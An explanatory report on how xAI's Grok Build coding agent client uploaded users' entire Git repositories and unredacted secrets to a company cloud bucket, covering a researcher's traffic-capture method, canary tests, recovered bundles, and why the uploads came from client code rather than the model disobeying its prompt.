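# How xAI's Grok Build coding agent uploaded users' entire codebases

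## Grok Build and what a coding agent normally sends to its maker

Grok Build is a coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to read, write and run code on a user's own computer. It is made by xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns. On July 12, 2026, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab showed in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* that the program was uploading users' entire code repositories, including past versions, to cloud storage that xAI controlled, whether or not the agent had opened the files. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that the uploads appeared to stop shortly afterwards without anyone installing an update, which suggested that the company had changed something on its servers. Musk promised on July 13 that xAI would delete all the user data it had received up to then, and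 on July 15 the company published the program's source code.

xAI appears under three names in news reports and its own documentation. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk first disclosed the name SpaceXAI in May, and the company officially adopted it about five months after the acquisition, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). On October 4 Musk posted that he would rename the unit again, to SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) connects this change to President Trump's push for "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." The program's code still contains the name xAI, which the rest of this report uses for the company.

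### From a $300 beta to free use

xAI released Grok Build as an early beta on May 14, 2026. It was the company's first coding agent, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) treated it as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic's Claude. Musk himself had conceded that xAI was behind in coding, noted Çelebi (2026), in *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent for developers*. At first the only people who could install the program were subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, a plan that cost $300 a month.

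Grok Build quickly became cheaper to use. On May 25 xAI opened the beta to subscribers on its ordinary SuperGrok plan and on X Premium Plus, a paid tier of Musk's social network. The Tech Outlook's *xAI launches an early beta of Grok Build* (2026) reproduces xAI's post. By July some use was free, and in one test cereblab got a message that the free allowance had run out, with an invitation to upgrade.

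Grok Build runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The user installs it with a single command and then signs in. xAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Build*, describes a "plan mode," in which the agent first proposes what it will do and the user approves the plan, comments on it or rewrites it. Changes then appear as a diff, a list of the lines removed and added. Larger jobs can go to several subagents working in parallel, and a "headless" mode lets scripts start the agent with nobody at the keyboard. xAI's product page, *Grok Build*, adds that plan mode blocks every edit until the user approves. These controls all concern what the agent does to files on the disk, and neither page mentions a control over what the program sends out.

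Many developers started using Grok Build only when Grok 4.5 came out. xAI released the model on July 8 and offered it in Grok Build the same day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk advertised it as a match for Opus, until recently Anthropic's top model family, at a lower cost. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, the newsletter writer Gergely estimated that it cost 60 to 70 percent less than models of similar coding ability. Developers could also use the model through other software, but Grok Build was the easiest option. cereblab's analysis appeared four days after the model's release.

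### What xAI told users about their code

TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI marketed the tool with the claim "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session." If xAI wrote those words, the uploads broke an explicit promise, which is worse than failing to disclose them.

The attribution is doubtful because TNW gives no source for the quotation, and the same article says Grok Build launched alongside Grok 4.5, although the tool was almost eight weeks old by then. xAI's launch post contains nothing like the quotation. Its closest line describes an agent that "runs right from your terminal," which tells readers where the program runs but doesn't address where the code is sent. The product page contains no promise about that either.

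Very similar wording appears in Noqta's *xAI Grok Build* (2026), a third-party blog post from two days after the launch. It lists a "local-first architecture" among the features and says that code "is not transmitted to xAI servers during a session." Noqta also recommends Grok Build as a second agent for work in which "the local-first guarantee matters," but cites no source for the guarantee in either place.

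xAI may still have made the claim somewhere. The launch post now opens with the wider availability of May 25, so its text is not exactly what readers saw on May 14, and a company can brief journalists without publishing anything. But Çelebi, writing the day after the launch and quoting xAI's original description of the product, reported no such claim. The likeliest reading is that "local-first" spread through coverage of the tool, and that TNW later took it for xAI's own language.

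A developer who had read that coverage would have found little from xAI to correct it. The researcher found no description of the uploads in the install script or the quickstart guide, but did not search all of xAI's documentation. xAI did not add a section on Grok Build to its security FAQ until July 28, more than two weeks after the disclosure, according to the change log in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026).

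xAI did use the phrase on July 15, in SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), but for a different arrangement. The company wrote that Grok Build "can now run fully local-first" if users compile the program themselves and connect it to a model running on their own hardware. Hardly anyone used a coding agent that way in July, and with a model on xAI's servers, a promise that no code ever leaves the machine could not have been literally true.

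### One request, step by step

A coding agent reads and writes files directly, runs commands and checks the results, as Engadget's *How to use SpaceXAI's Grok Build* explains. It relies on a client, a server and a model. The client is the program on the user's machine. It sends requests over the internet to the server, which is the maker's computer. The model runs behind the server, taking text as input and producing text as output. It has no access to the user's disk, so when it needs a file, it produces a line of text that the client treats as an instruction to open it.

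Suppose a developer runs an online shop whose checkout charges sales tax twice. The developer starts the agent in the shop's folder and asks it to fix the bug. The client adds standing instructions to the request, along with any project rules from a file called AGENTS.md and descriptions of the available tools, such as those for searching, reading and editing files. It then sends all this text, called the context, to the server.

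The model has not yet received any of the shop's code, so its first reply is a tool call, a short structured instruction to search the project for the word "tax." The client runs the search on the developer's machine and sends back the matching lines, which are the first code to leave the machine. The next reply is a tool call to read two files, cart.py and tax.py. The client adds their full text to the context and sends that to the server. Both files add the tax, so the next reply is an edit that removes one line from cart.py. The client shows the change as a diff, writes it to disk once the developer approves, and may then run the shop's tests. If a test fails, the client sends its output to the server and another round begins.

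Programmers call this cycle the agent loop. SpaceXAI's post on the source release lists the same steps: assembling the context, parsing the model's responses and dispatching the tool calls.

The agent therefore has to send some code off the user's machine to be useful, as do xAI's competitors' agents. Zed, a code editor with AI features, tells business customers in its documentation that even with its data-sharing options off, "prompts and code context are still sent to the relevant provider" to produce a response. In the analysis of Grok Build, cereblab acknowledged that any cloud coding agent must send code to its server to act on it. Gergely, a much harsher critic of xAI, also considered it normal for agents to transmit the parts of the code they have read.

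The amount of data sent depends on what the agent opens. In the shop example, the agent sends two files and a handful of search results. If the project has 500 other files, it doesn't send them. The requests are small for a modern connection. One that cereblab captured, which included the text of a test file of fake passwords, was about 48 kilobytes.

However, the agent rather than the developer chooses which files to open during the task, and it may open one that the developer would have preferred to keep private. The Hacker News (2026) stressed that when Grok Build read a credentials file in the July tests, the contents went to the model unredacted. The ordinary cycle therefore has a privacy problem even without a wholesale upload.

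After the model replies, the server can either discard the text or keep it, and companies call keeping it retention. The model needs the two files only while it works on the edit, but companies often keep data longer for their own reasons. xAI states in its current FAQ, SpaceXSI's *Security*, that it stores requests made through its API, the interface by which other companies' software uses its models, for 30 days by default in case of suspected abuse. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, it writes neither the prompts nor the answers to disk. Training a future model on the data would be a further step, and showing that data was sent or retained doesn't prove that it was used for training.

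### Repositories, bundles and buckets

The repository uploads happened outside this cycle. Describing them requires a few terms from Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code.

A repository is a project folder in which Git records the current and past versions of the files a developer chooses, called tracked files. The other files are untracked. Developers can have Git skip some of these, called ignored files, by listing them, usually in a file named .gitignore. Each time a developer records a new state of the tracked files, Git stores a commit, which is a snapshot with an author, a date and a short message. The chain of commits is the repository's history.

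A repository's history can reveal much more than its current files because it preserves content that has since been deleted. Suppose the shop's developer once typed the payment provider's password into tax.py, committed the file, and deleted the line a week later. The earlier commit still contains the password, and anyone who obtains the history can read it.

A Git bundle packs tracked files and their history into a single file. The standard command "git clone" turns the bundle back into a working repository, which let cereblab check what one of the captured uploads contained. Bundles do not include files that Git has never recorded.

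This matters most for .env files. A .env file is a plain text file for settings that a program needs but that should not appear in its code, typically database passwords and access keys for outside services. The one that cereblab planted for the tests had two lines, a made-up API key and a made-up database password. Developers commonly tell Git to ignore such files, but some end up tracked anyway, by oversight or because a small private project seemed safe enough. The contents of a tracked file can leave the machine in two ways. The agent may open the file during a task, which adds its text to the context, or the file may be included in a bundle of the whole repository, even if the agent never opened it. Keeping the file out of Git prevents the second but not necessarily the first, since an agent can read files that Git does not track.

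A bucket is a named container for files in rented cloud storage. xAI's was on Google Cloud and was named grok-code-session-traces. Google supplies the storage, and the company renting it decides who can read the files and how long to keep them. A file stays in the bucket until a person or an automatic rule deletes it. The shop's bug fix doesn't require a bucket, because the two files reach the model inside the request itself.

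## How Cereblab recorded the traffic, and what went to the model

Most of what people outside xAI know about the uploads comes from one document, which cereblab posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It gives no real name or employer, only the byline "Independent AI Safety Checker" and a link to cereblab.com. Two of the code projects used in the tests are named cereblab_api and cereblab_auth, so whoever runs the account apparently builds software too.

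Reports differ on whether one researcher or a group caught the tool. Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* quotes The Register, a technology news site, on the "researchers" who caught it, and the news article *SpaceXAI's Grok programming tool was uploading its users' entire codebase* also uses the plural. The Hacker News, TNW and The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* all describe one researcher. The document seems to be one person's work, since its author writes about "my own traffic on my own machine" and only occasionally uses "we". Several people could share a pseudonymous account, but the document contains no evidence of this.

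Reports also disagree about when the document appeared. Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026) gives Friday, July 10. The Stack gives Saturday, and TNW gives Sunday, July 12. Slashdot and *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase* both cite The Register, but Slashdot gives Sunday and the other article gives Monday, July 13. The GitHub page can't settle the question because it shows the date of the latest activity, not of creation.

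Sunday, July 12, is the best-supported publication date for the researcher's report, although a first version may have gone up on Saturday. The researcher revised the text as new tests came in. Monday is too late, because Axios wrote on Tuesday that the report came out "over the weekend," and xAI dated its first change to Grok Build's data retention to July 12. The Monday date probably comes from a retest that day, which found that the uploads had stopped. Hyrax is the only source for the Friday date.

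### Reading encrypted traffic

The researcher tested Grok Build version 0.2.93 on a Mac, signed in through a browser with an ordinary consumer account. The results therefore describe consumer accounts, and xAI has said that different rules apply to some business customers. The document also gives the program's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so that others can check whether they have exactly the same program.

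A program and a server normally encrypt the internet traffic between them, so nobody in between can read it. When the program connects, the server sends a certificate, a digital document that ties the server's name to an encryption key. The program accepts the certificate only if an authority on the computer's trusted list has signed it. This check stops a stranger on the network from posing as xAI's server.

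The owner of a computer can get around the check by adding a new authority to the list. cereblab did this with mitmproxy, a free program that acts as a proxy, meaning that it relays traffic between a client and a server. The steps were:

1. Install mitmproxy and run it once, so that it creates its own certificate authority.
2. Add that authority to the Mac's trusted list.
3. Start Grok Build with one setting that routes its traffic through the proxy and another that points it to the proxy's certificate.
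4. Give the agent a prompt and a test repository, and record every request that passes through.

When Grok Build then tried to reach cli-chat-proxy.grok.com, the xAI server that handles its requests, the proxy presented a certificate for that address that it had signed itself. The proxy was on the client's list of trusted signers, so the client set up an encrypted connection with it. The proxy decrypted each request, saved a copy, encrypted it again and sent it on to the real server, so neither the client nor the server had to behave differently.

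Some programs guard against this with certificate pinning, which means they store a record of the correct certificate and reject any other. Grok Build did not use pinning, but that isn't a security hole in itself. This way of intercepting traffic works only for someone who already controls the computer, so a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network could not have used it to read the uploads.

Grok Build's requests were encrypted on their way to xAI, which is why the researcher needed a proxy with a trusted certificate to read them. The common description of the .env files as sent "unencrypted," which Gergely used when criticizing xAI, is therefore wrong. But Grok Build did not remove or disguise the secrets before sending them, so xAI's server received them as readable text.

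### What the logs contain

For each request, a small script recorded the type, the server's name, the path, the size in bytes and the status code that came back. For requests to xAI's servers, it also saved the body, the data inside the request. Requests to /v1/responses, the model channel, carried the conversation and the files the agent had read. Requests to /v1/storage, the storage channel, carried archives and whole repositories. The client also sent usage data to Mixpanel, an outside analytics company, and to a separate address at grok.com.

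Finding a particular file in this traffic would be hard if its text could have come from somewhere else. The researcher therefore planted canaries, unique made-up strings that exist nowhere except in one test file. The fake secrets file contained these two lines:

```
API_KEY=CANARY7F3A9-SECRET-should-not-leave
DB_PASSWORD=CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS
```

If the second string appears in a captured request, that request contained the secrets file's contents. A text search is enough to check this, and no real password is at risk.

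A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code, and 200 means that it received the request and handled it successfully. A 200 response is better evidence than a record of outgoing data alone, because a server can reject what a client sends. During the tests, xAI's server rejected some model requests with 402 ("payment required") and 429 ("too many requests") when the free allowance ran out.

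A server can return a 200 status code whether it stores the data for years or discards it a second later. cereblab lists "transmission, acceptance, and storage" as proven, but the status codes alone don't prove storage. cereblab inferred it from the name of the channel and the name of the bucket, which appears both in the program and in a file that the client had prepared for upload. Those names made storage by far the most likely explanation, and xAI removed the remaining doubt when it announced that it was deleting coding data it had "previously retained."

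### The secrets file in the model request

The researcher had Grok Build read the files in the test repository, including the fake secrets file, and then searched the captured requests. One 48,070-byte request on the model channel contained both lines of the secrets file word for word. The rest of the request, including a list of messages and the model name grok-4.5, shows that it was a turn in the conversation with the model. The other canaries, which the researcher had put in ordinary source files and a README, also appeared in requests on this channel.

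Any cloud coding agent would have sent the file. The complaint is that the client didn't redact the secrets first, for example by replacing everything after "DB_PASSWORD=" with a placeholder. The model can usually repair a program without the password. In the online shop from the earlier example, an agent investigating a failed payment might open the .env file to check whether a setting's name is misspelled. The check requires only the name, but the client would also send the payment provider's key.

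The published tests show what happens once Grok Build has opened a secrets file, but not how often it opens one on its own initiative. The condensed instructions for repeating the test use the prompt "read every file," so one could object that the researcher told the agent to read the secrets. cereblab answered that the agent "reads liberally" and will open any file relevant to a task, including a .env file. That is plausible, but checking it would require running the agent on a series of ordinary tasks, which the published tests don't include.

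The test also does not show whether Grok Build had some form of redaction that the fake secrets did not trigger. Software that looks for secrets often searches for known formats, such as a key that begins with "sk-" followed by a long run of random characters. The fake secrets were made of readable words and matched no company's key format, so a filter of that kind could have missed them and still caught a real key. The researcher pointed this out and claimed only that this particular file was sent unredacted. A filter that checked the file's name or labels such as "DB_PASSWORD" would have caught the fake secrets, so the test does rule out that simpler protection.

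### The session archive

The same secrets also went into a second package, a compressed archive of about 16 kilobytes called session_state. Grok Build put it in ~/.grok/upload_queue, a folder on the user's disk where it collected files for upload as it worked. The client clears this folder as it goes, so the researcher copied the files out while the program was still running. The unpacked archive contained the fake API key, the fake database password and the other canaries.

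This is the more serious half of the first finding, because the archive was a separate copy and the model did not need it to answer. A developer who accepted that the agent would send the files it opened had no reason to expect the client to also package their contents for storage.

The document's summary says the server accepted the archive with a 200 status code, but the evidence for this is slightly weaker than the summary suggests. The published copy comes from a folder on the researcher's disk where files wait before they are uploaded. The log that cereblab cites for the server's acceptance comes from a different session, in which Grok Build uploaded part of a 12-gigabyte repository through the same channel. The saved model request has no status code either. The published files prove that the client sent the secrets in a request to the model and packed them for upload. The claim that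 the server accepted this archive is an inference from how it treated other uploads.

The server probably stored the 16-kilobyte archive. In the 12-gigabyte test, it accepted every upload on the storage channel, even after it began refusing model requests, and there is no obvious reason it would have rejected a much smaller file. The Hacker News wrote that the secrets landed in an archive "bound for storage" and that the file "was stored," but the saved evidence from the test with the 16-kilobyte archive directly supports only the first statement.

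### The control run

The researcher ran a control to find out whether the model channel carried only files the agent had read. The test repository contained a file called untouched_secret.txt with its own canary, and the prompt told the agent to reply "OK" and read nothing. None of the captured request bodies contained the canary. Together with the earlier test, this suggests that a file's contents reach the model channel only when the agent opens the file.

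The document states that this control does not rule out the upload of unread files through the storage channel. Archives and Git bundles store their contents in compressed form, so a search for the original text will usually miss a canary even if the file is inside. The researcher could not unpack the captured piece of the repository upload to check for this file. A later test recovered a different unread file from a captured repository bundle, which showed that the storage channel did carry unread files.

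The published appendix lists no saved capture from the control run, so readers have to rely on the researcher's account of it. That matters little here because the result favors xAI and matches how a coding agent ought to work.

### Missing logs

The saved evidence is uneven, but the researcher published hashes of the files that survived, so readers can confirm that a downloaded copy is unchanged. The hashes can't prove that the original capture was genuine. However, the researcher also published the commands, and by July 13 another user had reported finding records of repository uploads from the same version of Grok Build on a second Mac.

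| Test | What the researcher saved | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the fake secrets file | The model request and the session archive | The server's replies |
| Control with an unread file | A written description | The captured requests |
| Repositories of 64 MB, about 600 MB and about 3 GB | Notes on what appeared during the tests | The logs |
| Repository of about 12 GB | A log of requests, sizes and replies | The end of the upload and the exact prompt |

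The largest loss is the log of the 3-gigabyte test, which the researcher overwrote while testing other sizes. In that run, according to cereblab, the client sent pieces of the repository straight to a Google address that contained the name of xAI's bucket, so the log would have been the most direct evidence of where the data went. Cereblab wrote that anyone could repeat the capture once the free allowance reset, but xAI switched off the uploads before the end of July 13, and the log lines are still missing from the published version.

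The central finding still holds, because the researcher kept two uploaded repository bundles that anyone can unpack and search for the canaries. The missing logs mainly affect details, such as how the client divided up repositories of different sizes.

### A wrong conclusion, and why it was wrong

The researcher at first concluded that the largest uploads had failed, and that the client had then deleted the files from the user's disk without sending them. The researcher based this on nettop, a Mac tool that displays how much data each running program sends. It showed less than one megabyte leaving, although the client had prepared gigabytes.

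The reading missed the uploads for two reasons. It covered only one process (a running program), and Grok Build had handed the uploads to a second one. The client also sent some of the data directly to Google instead of through xAI's server, using presigned addresses, which are temporary web addresses that include permission to write a file. A tester who counted only the traffic to xAI's server would have missed that data even while monitoring the right process.

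The proxy recorded the uploads because it logged outgoing requests from any process that used it. The second process presumably inherited the proxy setting from the first. A canary in the captured traffic proves that the client sent the file, but a missing canary is weaker evidence that it did not, because the proxy would not have logged requests from a process that ignored the setting. The same applies to the control run.

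An earlier draft had also wrongly treated the emptying of the upload folder as a sign that the files had gone to xAI. The client empties the folder whether an upload succeeds or the client stops trying. cereblab withdrew that argument too, and the final version bases its claims about repository uploads on captured requests. The corrections make the document more credible because cereblab gave up both a conclusion that favored xAI and an argument that counted against it.

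### What the researcher did not claim

The document has a section on what its author had not proved, and much of the later coverage left those limits out. The tests covered one version of the program, in July 2026. They did not cover every kind of account or combination of settings, although the uploads continued with the "Improve the model" option turned off. Git tracked the fake secrets file, and the researcher did not test whether the client would also send a file that Git had been set to ignore. The Hacker News added that the analysis does not claim anyone at xAI read the code.

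The researcher did not claim that xAI trained its models on the data. A traffic capture could not show whether it did, because any training would happen on xAI's computers after the files arrived.

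## How the whole repository was packaged and uploaded

The best evidence that Grok Build uploaded whole repositories is a pair of requests the researcher captured on the storage channel. The body of each is a complete Git bundle.

### An unread file in the upload

For this test, cereblab added a small text file containing the string CANARY-XR47P2-NEVERREAD-UNIQUE to a real project, cereblab_api. The prompt was "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." An agent needs no code to do that, so the task could not explain any part of the project leaving the machine.

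During the run, the client sent a 152,102-byte request to /v1/storage, and xAI's server returned a 200 status code. The researcher ran "git clone" on the saved request body and recovered a repository with 47 files and four commits. The repository contained the planted file with its text intact.

An earlier attempt on the same project had produced weaker evidence. The free allowance ran out before the client sent any file contents, so the researcher had only a list the client had prepared for upload. The planted file was on the list, but this did not prove that xAI would receive more than file names. The researcher then moved the account to SuperGrok, which lifted the limit, and captured the bundle.

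The researcher repeated the procedure on cereblab_auth, a smaller, unrelated project, with a different string in the planted file. The client uploaded a 31,743-byte bundle, the server accepted it, and cloning the bundle recovered the new string. This makes it unlikely that something odd about the first project caused the upload. The same researcher ran both tests, though, so they can't show whether xAI treated other accounts the same way. Other users' logs are better evidence on that point.

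The security vendor Penligent's blog post *Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved* explains why the unread file matters so much. The file's full text was recovered from a request that the server had accepted, so the client must have sent the contents, not just a file name or a fingerprint. A large upload alone could consist of logs or cached data, and an archive on the user's disk might never leave it.

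Penligent also lists the string's absence from the model channel as a result of this test, but the researcher reported it for the earlier control run, which used a different file. The mistake does not weaken the finding, because opening the planted file would not have explained why a storage request contained 46 other files and the project's history.

### The steps of an upload

No single capture shows the whole process, so the researcher pieced it together from recorded network traffic, files the client had staged on disk, and text inside the program. A finished program usually still contains readable text, such as log messages and source file names, which a standard tool can list. This text is the weakest of the three sources because it shows only that code for a task exists, not that it ran.

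| Step | Kind of evidence | What the researcher found |
|---|---|---|
| Start a background process and collect the project's files | Text in the program | "spawning background coordinator" and "collecting workspace files" |
| List the files in a manifest | Staged files | A manifest with the planted file and the project's real source files |
| Put the data in a queue on the user's disk | Staged files | Copies made from the upload folder while the client was running |
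| Ask the server what it already has | Network traffic | One request to /v1/storage/batch_exists |
| Split large uploads | Network traffic | 73 pieces of about 75 MB each |
| Send the data to xAI's server | Network traffic | Two complete bundles, and 82 accepted uploads in the largest test |
| Store the data in the bucket | Text in the program and staged files | The bucket's name, and an address in it for each file |

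The check for duplicates relies on hashes. Next to the manifest, the client had staged a second file, metadata.json, which listed a destination in the bucket for each file in the project. Each destination started with gs://grok-code-session-traces/repo_changes_dedup/v2/ and ended with a SHA-256 hash of the file's contents. Files with the same contents have the same hash, so the client can send the server a list of hashes and then upload only the files the server doesn't have. If a developer changed one line of cart.py in the online shop from the earlier example, that file's hash would change but the hashes of the other 500 files would not, so the client would need to upload only cart.py again.

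That reading of the batch_exists request is based on its name and the "dedup" in the addresses, since the published log records the request's size and status but not its contents. Deduplication would make sense for a client that repeatedly copies the same project, as Grok Build apparently did. The program contains the file name after_codebase.tar.gz, and another user's logs show the client queuing a snapshot before and after each turn.

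According to cereblab, the client queued snapshots of about 3 gigabytes on every turn, and under load the queue could grow to tens of gigabytes and fill the user's disk. This bug could occur whether or not the uploads succeeded.

### Three formats for one project

The evidence suggests that Grok Build packed projects in more than one way. The requests that the researcher cloned were Git bundles. Text in the program refers to a tar.gz file, an ordinary compressed archive, and the staged metadata lists files one by one. cereblab concluded that the upload mechanism is a Git bundle. That is certainly true of the two small projects, but cereblab did not explain how the other formats fit in.

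One possible explanation is that a bundle misses much of what happens in a session with a coding agent. Git builds a bundle from its database of commits. As Penligent notes from Git's documentation, the bundle leaves out the working tree, which is the files as they currently stand on the disk. If the agent has just fixed the tax bug and the developer has not committed the fix, the bundle contains only the old code. Anyone who wanted to reconstruct the session would have to collect the new version separately. The addresses in the metadata include the words "repo_changes" and "supplemental," which might refer to a store for such changes, though this is a guess from the names.

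The researcher described cereblab_api as a project of 298 files when reporting the attempt that hit the free limit, but the clone from the later bundle had only 47. Untracked files, such as code libraries installed in the project folder, could explain the difference. If the manifest also covered those files, the client may have been preparing to send more than Git tracks. However, the researcher did not recover any untracked files from the uploads.

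xAI seems to have built the upload system on purpose. Text in the program refers to a component called xai-data-collector, with separate source files for the queue, the connection to storage and tracking which files the agent had opened. Another source file is named after a circuit breaker, a common mechanism that stops a program from retrying when a server keeps failing. Penligent takes these names as evidence that the component was intentional rather than an accidental reuse of the model request. The names don't show what xAI wanted the data for, or whether it meant to collect data from every consumer by default.

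### Identifying the bucket

The researcher's proxy recorded only the traffic to xAI's server, so the recording can't show where the data went next.

Text in the program provides some evidence that the files went to the Google Cloud Storage (GCS) bucket. It includes the bucket's name, Google's storage address and the message "Uploading bytes to GCS via proxy." The proxy is presumably xAI's own server, which passes the data along. The staged metadata is stronger evidence because the client produced it for a particular project and listed the bucket as the destination for that project's files.

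The log of the 3-gigabyte test is lost, but according to the researcher, the client first asked xAI's server to start a multipart upload and then sent the parts to presigned URLs at Google. Only someone with credentials for a bucket can issue such URLs. If this account is accurate, xAI's servers therefore had permission to write to the bucket.

cereblab concluded that the repositories went to Google, not Amazon, although the program also contains aws-sdk-s3, a code library for Amazon's storage service. The named destination and the traffic in the 3-gigabyte test both pointed to Google, and the Amazon library appears to serve an alternative route. The source code that xAI published two days after the uploads stopped supports this conclusion. Willison (2026), a software developer, found that it includes a file called upload/gcs.rs with code for sending data to a Google Cloud bucket. cereblab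 had found the same file name in the program itself.

### Testing larger repositories

The two cloned projects were tiny, so they didn't show whether xAI's server would refuse a large repository. To test this, the researcher made repositories of four sizes and filled them with random data. Random data barely compresses, so the client couldn't shrink a large repository into a small upload. Each test used a fresh session.

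| Size of the repository | How the client sent it | Size of each piece |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | One request to xAI's server | 50.5 MB |
| About 600 MB | Dozens of requests to xAI's server | About 7.5 MB |
| About 3 GB | Parts sent straight to Google | 50 MB |
| About 12 GB | Requests to xAI's server | About 75 MB |

The researcher reported a 200 status code for every upload at every size and found no limit on repository size. However, the settings that xAI's server sent to the client limited each file to 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte), so a larger video or database file may not have been uploaded.

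It isn't clear how the client chose an upload method. It sent the 3-gigabyte repository directly to Google, but went back to using xAI's server for the 12-gigabyte repository, with pieces ten times as large as those in the 600-megabyte test. The single request for the smallest repository was at least a fifth smaller than the repository itself, although random data should not have shrunk. The logs of the three smaller tests are gone, so nobody can check whether the rest of that repository was sent in another request.

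The Hacker News wrote that upload volume "tracked total repo size" across these tests. That is probably correct, but the published figures support it only weakly, because the 600-megabyte and 3-gigabyte rows have no totals and the researcher stopped the largest test partway through.

### 5.1 gigabytes against 192 kilobytes

The log of the 12-gigabyte test produced the most widely quoted number in the whole affair. It lists 73 large pieces on the storage channel, each within 30 or so bytes of 75,014,840. It also lists five requests on the model channel. The comparison is a single division:

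```
Storage channel, 73 large pieces:   5,476,083,317 bytes
Model channel, 5 requests:                196,705 bytes

5,476,083,317 / 196,705 = about 27,839
```

cereblab rounded this to 27,800. The log has ten more storage requests, nine small uploads and the check for duplicates, but together they come to only 144,688 bytes and make no difference to the result.

The comparison shows that the files must have reached xAI by a route that did not depend on the model, and not because the agent was reading them. The largest of the session's five requests to the model was 60,394 bytes, and no encoding can fit gigabytes of random data into five requests of about that size. This holds even if the prompt, which the researcher did not record exactly, told the agent to open every file.

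The timing supports this. The model channel hit the account's usage limit early in the session, and xAI's server refused four of the five model requests. Of the 83 storage requests the server accepted, 76 came at or after the first "too many requests" reply. A developer would have seen the message about the free limit while the client kept uploading gigabytes in the background.

The usage limit did seem to prevent an upload in the first attempt on cereblab_api, where the client never sent the files' contents. The results may have differed because the client finished uploads it had already started but did not begin new ones once the server began refusing the user's requests. In the 12-gigabyte test, the client sent its first storage requests before the "too many requests" replies. The researcher did not test this explanation.

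Axios gave the ratio as about 26,000, and the difference almost certainly comes from units. The 5.10 figure is in gibibytes (1,073,741,824 bytes each), and the 192 figure is in units of 1,024 bytes. Treating them as ordinary gigabytes and kilobytes gives 5,100,000,000 ÷ 192,000, or about 26,560, which Axios would then have rounded down. The ratio calculated from the exact byte counts is more accurate.

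The 192 kilobytes are everything the client sent to the model, including requests that the server refused. Axios wrote that the coding task "required just 192 kilobytes," but nobody measured what a task required.

We can also infer very little about an ordinary user from the ratio, which is so large because the researcher chose an enormous repository. The bundle from cereblab_auth was smaller than the 48,070-byte model request from the test with the fake secrets, so with a small project the storage channel might carry less data than the model channel. A developer's loss depended on what the repository contained, and even a 30-kilobyte bundle can contain a password.

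The upload was still going when the researcher ended the test, since the last line of the log records another accepted piece. A 12-gigabyte repository makes about 160 pieces of 75 megabytes, so the 73 pieces were a little under half. If the whole repository had been uploaded with no further model requests, the ratio would have risen to about 61,000.

Because the test stopped early, it proves only that xAI's server accepted 5.1 gibibytes from one project. Penligent warns against writing that xAI stored a complete 12-gigabyte repository. The researcher could not unpack any of the large pieces, so their format and exact contents are unknown. The evidence that the client sent whole repositories comes from the two small bundles.

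### Whether the model disobeyed

The capture shows an upload through a separate channel and "does not show what the model did," according to *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an editorial on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The editorial objects to the story that the AI ignored its instructions, which readers could easily take from The Hacker News's accurate statement that the recovered file was one "the agent had been told in plain terms not to open."

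The upload did not require the model to disobey the prompt. The model could only have done that by making a tool call to open a file, and the upload didn't need one. Programmers at xAI had written code that packed the repository and uploaded it. That code ran on the user's machine as part of the client, just as a photo app backs up pictures without anyone asking it to.

The prompt had no effect on this code. The client passed the sentence "Do not read or open any files" to the model as text, and the model may well have followed it. The result of the earlier control run, which used nearly the same prompt, is consistent with the model having obeyed. Confirming this for the two bundle tests would require searching the model requests for tool calls.

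People at xAI had decided what the client would collect, so only a change to the client or its settings could stop the uploads. Better training might stop a model from opening files that a user has forbidden it to open, but it would have made no difference here.

The same reasoning applies to permission rules. Many coding agents let users block access to certain files or require approval before the agent opens one. The client enforces these rules when it receives a tool call. Suppose the shop's developer had forbidden the agent to read anything outside the checkout folder. The client would have refused a request to open the neighboring payroll code but still included that code in the bundle, because Git tracks it. Grok Build's plan mode would not have helped either, since it blocks edits and the upload changed none of the project's files. The researcher did not test permission rules, but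 the upload has no step at which they would apply.

A rule against reading a file could still keep it out of the model channel and the session archive. If Git does not track a .env file, such a rule should be enough to keep its contents on the developer's machine.

Blocking the uploads on the network would also have been awkward. Requests to the model and to storage both went to cli-chat-proxy.grok.com and differed only in the URL path. Because the path is encrypted, a simple firewall can filter only by server name, and blocking that server would have disabled the agent. Uploads that went directly to Google used storage.googleapis.com, which many other programs also use. A company that decrypts and inspects its employees' traffic could have blocked only /v1/storage, but few individual developers have a setup like that, so most had to rely on the settings in Grok Build and in their xAI accounts.

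## What other users found, and which data was exposed

Both of the bundles that cereblab unpacked came from the researcher's own Mac, so they couldn't show whether the same thing had happened on other people's machines. A user called wetlink posted the most detailed check in a comment under cereblab's analysis on July 13. wetlink had run Grok Build on a second Mac, and its SHA-256 hash matched the published one, confirming that it was the same program. The new evidence came from a log that Grok Build keeps on the user's disk, at ~/.grok/logs/unified.jsonl.

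The log contained 339 "repo_state.upload.enqueued" entries across four repositories. In one session, the folder listed as the repository was the user's entire home directory, where a computer keeps a person's documents, pictures, settings and access keys.

The client queued one archive before each turn of the conversation and another after it, so the 339 entries correspond to about 170 turns, not 339 projects. Unlike cereblab's artificial prompts, the log apparently covers ordinary work. It suggests that a developer who used the tool regularly had the same few projects copied repeatedly.

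### Queued or received

An "enqueued" entry means the client had put an archive in line for upload. The client still had to send it, and xAI's server had to accept it. wetlink's comment includes no server replies for the 339 archives.

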